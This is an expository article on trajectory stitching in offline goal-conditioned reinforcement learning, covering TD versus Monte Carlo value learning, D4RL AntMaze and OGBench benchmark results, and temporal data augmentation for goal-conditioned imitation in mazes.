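# Trajectory stitching and long-range planning in sparse-reward maze navigation

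## How an agent can reach a goal that no recording reaches

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. The agent usually learns by trying actions and adjusting according to whether a reward follows. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed set of recordings of earlier movement before it takes any steps itself. Trajectory stitching is the ability to join pieces of different recordings, so that the agent can travel from a start to a goal even though no single recording runs from one to the other.

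Researchers mostly study stitching in simulated mazes, where a moving point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid robot must travel from one place to another. Mazes suit this research because recordings cross in corridors and at junctions, and because the routes can be very long. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmark tasks, includes a maze whose longest routes take the humanoid up to 3,000 steps. The agent receives a reward only on arrival.

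### States, goals and rewards

A state is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one instant. For a point in a maze, this is little more than two coordinates, while for a robot it also includes the angle and speed of every joint. An action is what the agent does in one time step, such as the force it applies at each joint. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the current state and the goal to an action. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, written *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₜ, where *s*ₜ is the last state.

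In offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a dataset of trajectories without rewards or goal labels. At test time, the experimenter supplies a start and a goal, and the agent has a limited number of steps to get there. Since the goal could be any state, the agent has to learn in advance to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible.

Two conventions are common for a reward that depends only on arrival. Under the 0/1 convention, the agent gets 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, and the attempt ends on arrival, so it gets the 1 only once. Under the −1/0 convention, it gets −1 for every step it spends away from the goal and 0 when it arrives. Both rewards are sparse because they change only when the agent arrives.

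The temporal distance *d*(*s*, *g*) is the smallest number of steps that takes the agent from state *s* to goal *g*. It is infinite if no route exists. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. If actions always have the same result (stochastic mazes need separate treatment), then the best possible value of a state under the 0/1 convention is simply

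*V*(*s*, *g*) = γ^*d*(*s*, *g*)

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method on this identity. An estimate of value is also an estimate of distance, so an agent that always steps towards higher value takes the shortest route. When the reward is −1 per step and 0 at the goal, the discounted value is −(1 − γ^*d*)/(1 − γ), which is γ^*d* shifted and rescaled. Without discounting, the value is −*d*.

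### Why a distant goal gives a weak signal

With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.37. At 1,000 steps the value is about 0.00004, and at 3,000 it is less than a trillionth. The agent chooses a direction by comparing the values of neighbouring states, and the difference between them shrinks just as fast. Moving one step closer adds about 0.004 to the value at a distance of 100, and about 0.0000004 at a distance of 1,000. The ratio between neighbours stays at about 1% at every distance, so in principle the information is always there. But a network that fits the values themselves, with errors of even a thousandth, cannot represent these differences far from the goal.

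Changing the reward convention does not help much. Under −1/0 rewards with the same discount, every distant state has a value close to −100, so the differences between them also vanish. Under the original convention, a discount factor of 0.999 raises the value at 1,000 steps to 0.37, but moving one step closer adds only 0.0004. Zhou and Kao (2025) write in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that sparse rewards and discounting together make it nearly impossible to tell which of two actions is better for a distant goal.

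Dropping the discount altogether leaves a subtler difficulty. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, point out that a wrong step towards a faraway goal costs very little, since the agent can correct it on the next step, so a good action is only slightly better than a bad one. They work this out for an agent on a line that can step left or right, with −1/0 rewards and no discount. The true value is minus the distance, *T*. They assume that the learned value carries random error in proportion to its size, with σ as the proportion, and compare the estimates one step to either side. The chance of choosing the wrong direction is then

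Φ(−√2 / (σ√(*T*² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put in an error of 10%. At a distance of 10 the agent picks the wrong direction about 8% of the time, at 100 about 44%, and at 1,000 it is all but tossing a coin. The model probably overstates the trouble, because it treats the errors at adjacent states as independent, and a neural network's errors at two nearly identical inputs tend to go the same way. Still, the direction of the effect is right, and Park and colleagues did see noise grow with distance in their experiments.

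### Hindsight relabelling

An even more basic problem with sparse rewards is that the agent may never find one to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a toy task. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target row. No target is more than *n* flips away, but 40 bits have about a trillion possible rows, so an agent exploring by trial and error will practically never hit the target. It gets the same reward at every step and has nothing to learn from. A standard algorithm, the Deep Q-Network, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

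Hindsight Experience Replay reuses a failed attempt by replacing the original goal with the state the agent ended in, so the attempt counts as a success. The paper compares this to a hockey player who misses the net on the right but can still learn that the same shot would have scored had the net been further to the right. With this change, the same Deep Q-Network solved the bit-flipping task for up to 50 bits.

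The swap is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces relabelling back to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993 and lists the assumptions of the 2017 version, which are a yes-or-no reward for each goal and a known rule for which goal a given state achieves. Both assumptions are met automatically when goals are states, as in the mazes.

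Relabelling matters even more for offline learning, because the recordings come without goals and it supplies all of them. It also yields many examples. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains about half a million pairs of an earlier and a later state, and for each pair the recording shows how to get from one to the other and how long it took.

Each of those pairs, however, lies on a single trajectory, so relabelling cannot show how to reach a state that only another trajectory visits. An algorithm can still pick such a state as the goal, and most do. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sampler as choosing between the current state, a later state on the same trajectory, and a random state from the whole dataset. When the goal is random, the recording usually never reaches it, so there are no steps to count. Whether the agent learns anything from such a goal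 then depends on how it learns values.

### Two trajectories that cross

Suppose a dataset contains two short trajectories. Trajectory 1 runs S, J, X, and trajectory 2 runs Y, J, G. The agent starts at S, its goal is G, and the discount factor is 0.9. Because both trajectories pass through the junction J, the agent can take the route S, J, G. This route takes two steps, so the correct value for S is 0.9² = 0.81.

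Monte Carlo (MC) learning fits each state's value to what followed it on the trajectory. The target is γ^*k* if the agent reached the goal *k* steps later and 0 if it never did. On trajectory 2, Y is two steps from G and gets 0.81, and J is one step away and gets 0.9. On trajectory 1, the agent went on to X and never reached G, so S and J both get 0. J's value is the average of its two targets, 0.45.

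Temporal difference (TD) learning fits each value to the discounted value of the next state. For a fixed goal, the goal has value 1, and every other state has 0.9 times the value of the best state that a recorded action leads to. All the other values start at 0. In the first round of updates, J has recorded exits to X, with value 0, and to G, with value 1. The algorithm uses the larger value, so J gets 0.9. In the second round, the recorded step from S to J gives S the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent can now go from S to J as in trajectory 1, and from J to G as in trajectory 2.

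It is useful to add a version of TD learning that averages over the recorded exits instead of taking the best:

| State | MC | TD, average over recorded exits | TD, best recorded exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| S | 0 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MC values for S and Y should be equal, because both states lead to J in one step and the same choices are open from there. MC learning gives one of them 0.81 and the other 0 only because the recordings turned different ways at J. TD learning cannot make this mistake, because it calculates both values from its estimate for J, which draws on all the data about J.

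With only one exit from S, the agent could hardly choose wrongly there under either method. A third recording, from S to a dead end, Z, gives it a choice. MC learning assigns both exits a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer J. TD learning, using the best recorded exit from each state, assigns 0.81 to the step to J and 0 to the step to Z.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives an everyday example of the same thing. A driver with long experience of the commute home moves to a new office building but still joins the highway at the same place, which corresponds to J. A driver learning by MC has to complete whole drives from the new car park before having any estimate for it, whereas TD needs only one trip as far as the highway, because the driver already has a good estimate from there. Sutton and Barto call updating one estimate from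 another "bootstrapping".

This also explains why random goals are useful for TD learning. If the step from S to J is relabeled with the goal G, MC learning can only record a failure. Chowdhury and colleagues stress that a TD target needs only a single transition and a goal, which can come from different trajectories. The drawback is that value propagates back one step per update, so a goal thousands of steps away needs thousands of successive updates, each inheriting the errors of the one before.

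The maximum in the TD rule has to range over recorded actions only, because the agent cannot try an action missing from the data and find out that it has overrated it. Random goals also cause trouble in policy training. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) warns that they tend to produce negative examples, which can make the policy worse than one trained without random goals. In the OGBench experiments, Park and colleagues usually got better policies by drawing the policy's training goals only from later on the same trajectory, except on datasets of short or random movement. They were surprised that such policies could still stitch to some degree, but found this rather unsatisfying because the ability then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

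### Three abilities with one name

Researchers use "stitching" to mean several things. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of them, which clears up much confusion about which algorithms can stitch.

A TD method can need less data to learn that a rare shortcut is good. Suppose that many recordings take a long route from a start to a goal and one or two take a short route. The method can assemble more examples of the short route from pieces of other trajectories. It can also improve on the policy that produced the data by choosing the better exit at J instead of averaging over the exits. In the table, averaging gives 0.45, a behavioural value that measures how soon the agent arrives if it keeps acting as the data did. Choosing the better exit gives the optimal value, 0.9.

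The remaining ability is connecting a start and a goal that never occur on the same trajectory. The maze benchmarks with short recordings are designed to test this ability, and "stitching" refers to it from here on. Stitching does not require the maximum. TD learning with plain averaging gives S a value of 0.405, which is too low but far enough above 0 to draw the agent towards J.

More recordings of the same kind would not help. If one robot made trajectory 1 and always goes from S to X, and another made trajectory 2 and always goes from Y to G, a million recordings from these two robots would still contain no trajectory from S to G. But a policy trained to copy the pooled recordings, without labels showing which robot made each one, turns either way at J with equal probability. If it starts from S and Y equally often, a quarter of its runs go from S to G. It visits each of the five states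 as often as the two robots did between them, but some of its runs pair a start with an end that no recording pairs. Ghugare and colleagues call the ability to cope with such new pairings combinatorial generalisation. They argue that ordinary supervised learning does not guarantee it, because the guarantee for supervised learning covers only test pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs.

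Better recordings would not remove the need for stitching. Even if trajectories 1 and 2 were each the shortest possible route to their robot's destination, the pair S and G would still be missing from the recordings. Park and colleagues make this point in OGBench, where they use the term "goal stitching" to distinguish this kind of stitching from the repair of poor behaviour. Their example is a robot arm with recordings of moving one object at a time, which has to move two in succession at test time.

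The number of start and end pairs missing from the dataset also grows quickly with the number of recordings. If 100 recordings cross at one junction, each with its own start and end, the agent could in principle make 10,000 different journeys, but the dataset contains only 100 of them. Expert recordings would make each of those 100 journeys shorter without adding new pairs.

### When trajectories only pass close by

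The example relied on both trajectories passing through exactly the same state, J. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) calls this exact stitching, where the data contains one trajectory from the start to a waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, the trajectories share no waypoint. One leads from the start to a state J₁, the other leads from a different state J₂ to the goal, and the agent has to connect J₁ to J₂.

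Paths through a grid with a few dozen squares often meet exactly, but the paths of a continuous body almost never do. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant walking on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The ant's path often crosses itself, but the fly's hardly ever does, because curves have much more room to miss each other in three dimensions. The simulated robots move in far more dimensions than the fly. OGBench's simulated ant has 8 degrees of freedom and its humanoid has 21. Dividing the range of each of the simulated ant's joints into just ten intervals gives a hundred million poses, before counting where the robot is in the maze or how fast any part of it is moving. The same division gives 10^21 poses for the humanoid. Two robots can therefore walk down the same corridor and round the same corner without ever sharing a state, even at this crude precision.

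If the algorithm kept its values in a table, as in the example, it could not stitch the trajectories together. J₂ would get 0.9 from the trajectory that continues to G, but J₁ would get 0, and so would S, which leads only to J₁. A neural network can join the trajectories through generalisation. It gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so when training raises the value of J₂, it also raises the value of J₁, and the TD update can then carry that value back to S.

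This weakens the contrast between TD and MC learning. If a network spreads values between similar states anyway, an MC method may also do some stitching, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues report that it does on tasks with blocks on a grid. Spreading values this way also introduces an error that cannot occur with a table. Two points on either side of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, but walking from one to the other may take hundreds of steps. A network that treats them as neighbours will join two trajectories through the wall.

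## D4RL AntMaze: the first standard test and what its scores show

Before 2020, researchers mostly tested offline reinforcement learning on recordings of agents practising the same task as the test. In *D4RL*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued that this gave a misleading sense of progress, because recordings that are easy to collect usually show behaviour aimed at a different goal. They released a set of tasks with data less closely matched to the test. Two groups of those tasks, Maze2D and AntMaze, became the first standard test of stitching.

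### The mazes and the recordings

The agent in Maze2D is a ball that moves in two dimensions. In AntMaze it is a four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to walk. Both environments come in three layouts. Umaze is a single corridor bent into a U, while medium and large have junctions, dead ends and longer routes. OGBench estimates that the longest AntMaze task can be completed in about 400 steps. The ant's reward follows the 0/1 convention.

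Fu and colleagues recorded the ball's movements using a planner with a map of the maze. The planner picked a random goal and planned a series of waypoints to it, and a hand-written controller pushed the ball from each waypoint to the next. When the ball reached the goal, the planner picked another and recording continued. Because the ant has to coordinate eight joints to move, Fu and colleagues first trained a policy to walk it to a given point, then gave that policy the planner's waypoints one at a time.

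In this procedure, the controller remembers which waypoints it has passed, but the ant's state does not include that memory. Two recordings can therefore show the ant turning different ways from the same state, a side effect that the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* page describes for a later version of the data.

AntMaze has six datasets of a million steps each. In the basic umaze dataset, the ant always walks from one fixed start to one fixed goal. In the "diverse" datasets, one for each layout, it walks from random starts to random goals. In the "play" datasets, which exist only for the medium and large layouts, it walks between hand-picked starts and destinations, which need not include the test goal. At test time, the agent always has the same start and goal.

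Fu and colleagues meant Maze2D as a simple test of stitching, and AntMaze as the same test with a body that is harder to control.

### The scores of 2020

D4RL rescales every score so that random actions get 0 and a reference performance gets 100. An AntMaze score is close to the percentage of attempts that succeed, because each attempt earns either 1 or 0. For Maze2D the reference is the hand-written controller, so a better agent can score above 100.

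The early AntMaze scores, now only of historical interest, were much lower on the medium and large mazes than on umaze, the smallest. Plain imitation, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, scored 65 and 55 on the two umaze datasets and 0 on the other four. Among methods that learn values, the best scores were 79 and 70 on umaze, but no more than 8 on medium and 7 on large. Maze2D was also hard: imitation scored 4, 30 and 5 on its three layouts, and the best offline method on the large one reached only 41.

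Fu and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns by practising in the maze instead of from recordings. It scored 0 on all six AntMaze tasks, even in the U-shaped maze. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding a first reward by trial and error.

Because so many scores were zero, Fu and colleagues had to check that the larger mazes were solvable at all. They plotted the trajectories and found that these covered most of the maze. The data therefore includes examples of how to cross most of the maze, but this coverage doesn't establish whether a single trajectory already contains both the start and goal of the test. The case for AntMaze as a stitching test depends on whether one does.

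### Does success require stitching?

According to Ghugare and colleagues, most of the start and goal pairs in the D4RL maze tests already occur together in the training data. They say this is because the policy that collected the data started in one region and headed for one of several goal regions, and the tests draw their starts and goals from similar regions. An agent can then succeed by following one recording, or several similar ones, from beginning to end.

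Their description does not quite match the 2020 paper, in which the diverse datasets have random starts. The overlap is likely under either description, because the recordings are goal-directed runs through corridors, and any run that passes the test's start and later its goal contains the pair. A million steps is enough for 2,500 crossings of the longest route. The size of the overlap is unclear, since Ghugare and colleagues give no percentage and their drawing of the D4RL data shows the routes of the collecting policies rather than the recorded trajectories.

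Ghugare and colleagues found another shortcut. The recorded agent's direction depends largely on its location. Along the top row of the umaze, for instance, it always moves right. A policy can therefore do well by learning which way to move at each location, without using the goal. For their own experiments, the researchers built new datasets without these two flaws.

If the overlap is real, a policy that only copies recorded actions should do reasonably well once it is given the goal, and it does. Park and colleagues tested goal-conditioned imitation, which takes the goal as an input, and it scored 41 and 39 on the two large datasets despite having no mechanism for joining trajectories. Plain imitation, which is not given the goal, scores 0 on both in *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It most likely failed because, without the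 goal, a policy has no basis for choosing which recorded turns to copy.

The same reasoning casts doubt on a recent argument that AntMaze does require stitching. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that copies recorded actions given the total reward still to come. It scores less than 1 on the medium datasets and 0 on the large ones. The paper argues that with a single reward on arrival, this total indicates only whether a whole trajectory succeeded, so the model cannot pick out the useful stretches of a failed one. But in the same table, RvS, an imitation method that takes the goal's location as an input, scores 58 and 67 on the medium datasets and about 33 on both large ones. Its large-dataset scores are twice those of the TD method CQL, though lower than the 40 and 48 of IQL, another TD method. The Decision Transformer's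 low scores could therefore be due to missing information about the goal as easily as to a failure to stitch.

High-scoring methods may still stitch trajectories. Goal-conditioned imitation scores at most about 40 on the large mazes, while the best methods score close to 90. Some of that gap could come from joining trajectories, but it could also come from choosing the better of several complete recordings or from walking more reliably than the recorded ant. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

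Some papers still repeat the original description. Hao and colleagues present the six datasets as an explicit test of stitching, and *GoldenStart* (2026) says that the setup was designed for that purpose, which was indeed the intention. Park and colleagues list D4RL AntMaze as not testing stitching, but they cite Ghugare and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent finding.

### One goal or five

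Park and colleagues also object that researchers often took a method meant to reach any goal, trained it on D4RL, and tested it only on the one original goal. To see whether this matters, Park and colleagues ran six methods on the two large D4RL datasets and on their own AntMaze data for the same layout, where they average over five start-goal pairs.

| Method | D4RL large-diverse, one goal | D4RL large-play, one goal | OGBench large, five goals |
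|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC (goal-conditioned imitation) | 41 | 39 | 24 |
| GCIVL (one-step backups of state values) | 64 | 58 | 16 |
| GCIQL (one-step backups of action values) | 64 | 55 | 34 |
| QRL (a learned distance between states) | 37 | 38 | 75 |
| CRL (Monte Carlo values) | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| HIQL (a policy that sets subgoals for another) | 87 | 87 | 91 |

On the D4RL large-diverse data with one goal, GCIQL and GCIVL both score 64 and QRL scores 37, so a researcher who saw only these results would choose GCIVL over QRL. With five goals, QRL rises to 75, while GCIQL falls to 34 and GCIVL to 16. These changes are much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 14 points for QRL on large-diverse and 10 or less for GCIQL in both tests.

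Park and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate these methods on a single goal. This is sensible, since one pair of start and goal shows only whether the agent has learned one route. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of goals, because the training data changed too. They describe the D4RL data as tailored to its one task, while theirs comes from a noisy expert that keeps walking to random goals. Some of the reversal may come from QRL coping better with that kind of data. Training on one dataset and testing the same policies on one goal and then on five would separate the two causes.

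The two methods at the top, HIQL and CRL, are the same in all three columns, so single-goal testing did not mislead about everything.

### What the best methods score now

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, call D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark". Three methods from 2026 give an idea of current results on AntMaze. QHyer, by Lei and colleagues, is a sequence model that copies recorded actions given an estimate of how likely they are to lead to the goal. ReBRAC-v2, which Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) built from many small engineering improvements, combines TD learning with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. VRQL, by Hao and colleagues, generates several candidate actions and pushes the policy away from those with low estimated values.

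| Dataset | QHyer | ReBRAC-v2 | VRQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 98.4 | 99.3 | 100 |
| umaze-diverse | 97.1 | 91.7 | 96 |
| medium-play | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89 |
| medium-diverse | 94.0 | 89.5 | 84 |
| large-play | 44.2 | 83.4 | 89 |
| large-diverse | 57.5 | 86.5 | 85 |
| Mean | 80.6 | 90.2 | 90 |

Scores on umaze and medium no longer usefully distinguish these methods. Scores on the large mazes can still identify a weaker method, as QHyer's results show, but they do little to rank the leaders. On large-diverse, VRQL scores 85 with a standard deviation of 5 between training runs, and Hao and colleagues list three rivals at 83 or 84. HIQL had already reached 88 and 86 on the two large datasets in 2023. Maze2D has the same problem, at least in its smaller layouts. QHyer scores 173 on the medium layout, where the hand-written controller scores 100.

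Scores near the ceiling on D4RL AntMaze can hide large differences in how well methods handle a longer maze. Hao and colleagues compare VRQL with two related methods, FQL and DriftQL. On D4RL AntMaze, FQL and DriftQL both average 84, and VRQL averages 90. On the giant ant maze from OGBench, FQL succeeds 9% of the time, DriftQL 60% and VRQL 74%.

Small differences between top scores are also hard to trust because the same method can score very differently in different papers. DriftQL scores 84 on large-diverse in Hao and colleagues' table but 54 in Tarasov and Katzschmann's. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports clear improvements over FQL on the large mazes, but Hao and colleagues list the Q-Flow method at 17 and 26 on those mazes and FQL at 84 and 83. When Park and colleagues reimplemented older methods with careful tuning, CRL rose from 54 to 79 on large-diverse and GCIQL from 30 to 64. QRL fell from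 52 to 37, at least partly because the earlier figure was the best score reached during training, while theirs is an average over the last three evaluations.

Scores also can't be compared across versions of the data. The original recordings depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more, so Younis and colleagues regenerated the data. On their version, plain imitation scores 20 and 16 on the large datasets instead of 0, and 98 on umaze instead of about 55. They too report the best score reached during training, which raises every method's results, but the jump of about 40 points on umaze probably comes more from the data.

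### What AntMaze can still test

Park and colleagues criticize D4RL AntMaze but still call it an excellent task for offline reinforcement learning in general. An agent must learn both to walk on four legs and to navigate a maze, using data collected largely for other purposes and a reward that comes only at the end. The larger layouts also test whether a method can propagate this sparse reward signal back over a few hundred steps. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) uses them for this purpose, with maze size as a way to lengthen the horizon and the diverse datasets as a way to make the recorded outcomes more variable.

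Scores on the large mazes rose from single figures in 2020 to almost 90, which is real progress on that task. VRQL and ReBRAC-v2 made this progress while learning to reach only the one goal used in the test, so their scores are not evidence that they could reach other places in the maze.

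## Goal-conditioned imitation on mazes split into regions

Goal-conditioned imitation has no mechanism for joining trajectories, but it succeeded in roughly a third to two-fifths of attempts on D4RL's large ant mazes, depending on the implementation. D4RL's recorded trajectories probably already contain most of the test routes, so this score doesn't show whether the method can stitch. Ghugare and colleagues argued that the method isn't guaranteed to stitch, and they made new datasets in which no trajectory contains both the start and the goal of a test.

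### Copying actions with an outcome attached

Goal-conditioned imitation, or behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the current state and a goal. To make a training example, the algorithm draws a trajectory at random, picks a state *s* on it together with the action *a* that followed, and picks a later state on the same trajectory as the goal *g*. It then adjusts the policy π to increase

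log π(*a* | *s*, *g*)

on average over many such examples. The justification is that the agent took action *a* in state *s* and did later reach *g*, so *a* is at least one way to set off. The method never compares it with other ways. If two-thirds of the recordings from *s* to *g* go the long way round and one-third take a short cut, a perfectly trained policy goes the long way two-thirds of the time.

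In *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reduced the idea to a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network receives an outcome, which can be a goal or the average reward over the rest of the trajectory. For the ant mazes, they used the goal's two coordinates.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network with the architecture of the GPT language models. Its input is a sequence of the state, action and return-to-go at each of the last few time steps. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory. The network learns to predict each action from the entries before it. At test time the user enters a high return-to-go, such as 1 for success, and subtracts each reward as it arrives. For tasks with many goals, researchers can replace the return-to-go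 with the goal, as Ghugare and colleagues did.

### Early claims that imitation can stitch

Chen and colleagues reported stitching in a small shortest-path task. They trained the Decision Transformer on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each through a graph of 20 nodes, then used it to generate short paths to a goal node. Its paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them did not occur in any single walk. To get this result, they multiplied the model's predictions of return by a formula favouring short paths, which they did not use in their other experiments. The model may also have been finding shorter routes between start and goal nodes that some walk had already connected, rather than connecting new pairs. A thousand walks contain around 50,000 pairs of an earlier and a later node, and 20 nodes allow only 380 different pairs, so the walks probably include most reachable pairs.

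The Key-to-Door task shows what the Decision Transformer does well. The agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and open a door in a third, with a reward only at the door. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL, a TD method. But plain imitation of only the successful episodes scored 95.1%, so the task could be solved without stitching parts of different episodes together.

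Emmons and colleagues found that RvS with goals averaged 53.5 over the six D4RL ant-maze datasets, compared with 50.6 for CQL's published scores and 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. They called the result surprising, because researchers usually credited TD learning with the ability to stitch, and they speculated that a goal's coordinates help the network to generalise across space. Their own table contains a simpler explanation for the large mazes. Imitating only the successful trajectories scored 28 and 34 there, against 32 and 37 for RvS, so most of RvS's score was available without the failed recordings. RvS also trails IQL, a TD method missing from their comparison, which averages 63 on the same six datasets in the table that accompanies QHyer.

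Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, reached the opposite conclusion about policies conditioned on a return. They proved that in a deterministic world such a policy is optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return and the recordings include trajectories from each start that achieve it. A stitching task fails this condition by definition, because no recorded trajectory from the start reaches the goal. They also give an example in which trajectories from one data source always take the bad exit from a shared state, while those from another always take the good one. They argue that even with unlimited recordings, a return-conditioned policy can fail to combine the two sources, because it learns from the outcomes of whole trajectories.

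Longer horizons make this worse, because when the recorded agent acts at random, its chance of taking an unbroken run of good actions falls exponentially with the length of the run. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' deterministic examples, the number of trajectories needed grows like 10^(*H*/2) for a horizon of *H* steps, which is ten billion at *H* = 20. By contrast, TD learning needs only enough recordings of each individual step.

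These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied policies conditioned on returns, while the good ant-maze scores came from policies conditioned on goals. When Emmons and colleagues conditioned RvS on reward, its average score fell from 53.5 to 25.6. The negative result from Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore did not cover goal-conditioned imitation, but Ghugare and colleagues' argument does.

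### Why infinite data does not help

Neither robot in the crossing example ever travels from S to G, however long they record. Ghugare and colleagues generalize this argument. Each trajectory has a context *h*, drawn before it starts, such as which robot to use or where to send it. The policy for that context, β*ₕ*, controls the agent throughout the trajectory, but the recordings do not include *h*. In goal-conditioned imitation, each training example takes its state and goal from a single trajectory, and therefore from a single policy β*ₕ*.

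Now pool all the recordings and clone them without goals. The resulting policy is

β(*a* | *s*) = Σ*ₕ* β*ₕ*(*a* | *s*) *p*(*h* | *s*)

where *p*(*h* | *s*) is the probability that context *h* produced a recording, given that the recording passes through *s*. In effect the pooled policy draws a fresh context at every step, whereas the original collectors drew one and stuck to it. A classic theorem states that the pooled policy visits each state just as often, after discounting, as the collectors did between them. It would be easy to conclude that it also produces the same pairs of states and goals. Ghugare and colleagues disprove this with a world of five states.

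Their example has the same structure as the crossing at J. One policy goes from state 2 through 3 to 5, and the other from 1 through 3 to 4, so no recording contains the pair (2, 4). But the pooled policy, starting from state 2, reaches state 4 with discounted probability γ²/2, or 0.405 with a discount factor of 0.9. TD learning with averaging gave S the same value.

The example proves that a policy that fits its training examples perfectly is not guaranteed to choose the correct action for the pair (2, 4). It may still choose correctly, since the network outputs an action for every input and may generalise usefully.

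Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers, differing only in their random seed, on a similar five-state world. Three reached the goal, having learned to go up from the start state whatever the goal was. The other seven had learned to go right whenever this goal was requested, whatever the current state. Both rules fit the recordings perfectly, so the training objective favours neither. The researchers then changed the data so that the correct action at the start depended on the goal, and all ten failed. In a seven-state world, the same kind of change reduced the number of successes from ten out of ten to none.

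They conclude that when this kind of imitation seems to stitch, it has picked up an accidental regularity in the data. They compare this to image classifiers that recognise water birds by the water behind them, except that a classifier should ignore the background, whereas a policy has to use both the state and the goal. The toy worlds support this conclusion, but five or seven states give a network very little to generalise from. Coordinates in a maze at least indicate which places are near each other, so the argument needed to be tested in mazes too.

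### Mazes divided among several policies

For that test, Ghugare and colleagues kept D4RL's point and ant mazes in all three sizes but replaced the recorded data. They assigned each data-collecting policy its own region of the maze, with only a small overlap between regions. Within its region, a policy travelled between random starts and random goals. The agent's direction could therefore no longer be predicted from its location, whereas in the D4RL data it largely could. At test time, the agent had to travel between two places in different regions. Each maze had two to six such pairs.

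They trained RvS and a goal-conditioned Decision Transformer on these datasets, with five random seeds each. Both performed poorly, and the paper describes the amount of stitching as very low. It shows the success rates in bar charts, without a table of scores. The change of data is the most likely cause of the poor results, since both methods had moderate or good results on other offline tasks and RvS had done fairly well in the same mazes when trained on D4RL's data.

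If the argument is right, more data of the same kind should not help. Ghugare and colleagues tested this by training the Decision Transformer on 10 million transitions from the point mazes, ten times as many as before, and its average success barely improved. Adding layers to the original three had no effect. In both cases, the Decision Transformer still did worse than a version trained with the remedy described below.

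The run with more data is good evidence for the argument. The run with deeper networks is weaker evidence because the argument implies nothing about network size, and because the researchers varied only the depth of one architecture in the easier of the two kinds of maze. Bortkiewicz and colleagues later found that larger networks do help a Monte Carlo method to stitch.

### Swapping the goal for one on another trajectory

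If the trouble is that certain pairs never occur in training, one remedy is to manufacture them. Ghugare and colleagues call their way of doing this temporal data augmentation. It adds about five lines of code to goal-conditioned imitation:

1. Before training, sort all recorded states into clusters of similar states with the standard k-means algorithm.
2. Draw a state *s*, its action *a* and a later state *g* from one trajectory, as usual.
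3. With probability one half, draw another state *w* from the same cluster as *g*. It will often lie on a different trajectory.
4. Pick a random later state on *w*'s trajectory and use it as the goal instead of *g*.
5. Train the policy to predict *a* from *s* and the new goal.

In the crossing example, the algorithm might draw S, the action that leads to J, and J as the goal. J also lies on the second trajectory, which continues to G, so the swap replaces J with G as the goal. The policy then trains on an example that is not in the recordings, in which it moves from S towards J when the goal is G. The two trajectories need only pass through the same cluster, so the method can be used with an ant, whose trajectories almost never share a state.

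The swap improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of the six mazes. A version that clustered states by their *x* and *y* coordinates alone, ignoring the angles and speeds of the ant's joints, did better still. When the agent received only images, the researchers clustered the raw images by their numerical difference, and the swap helped RvS on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three. Across all ten environments, the largest improvement was a factor of 2.5. The number of clusters did not need careful tuning. The researchers used 20, 40 and 80 for the three maze sizes, and on the medium point and ant mazes the swap beat plain imitation with every number they tried.

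The remedy changes only the goals, so its success supports the diagnosis that the missing pairs held imitation back. The remedy depends on knowing which states are close, which Ghugare and colleagues name as its main limitation. Their proof that the swap produces sensible goals assumes that an agent is about equally likely to reach any two neighbouring states. Two points on either side of a thin wall violate this assumption. If they land in one cluster, the policy learns to head for a place it cannot reach from there, or can reach only by a long detour. With just 20 clusters in a maze, this could plausibly happen, though the scores suggest that it did little damage.

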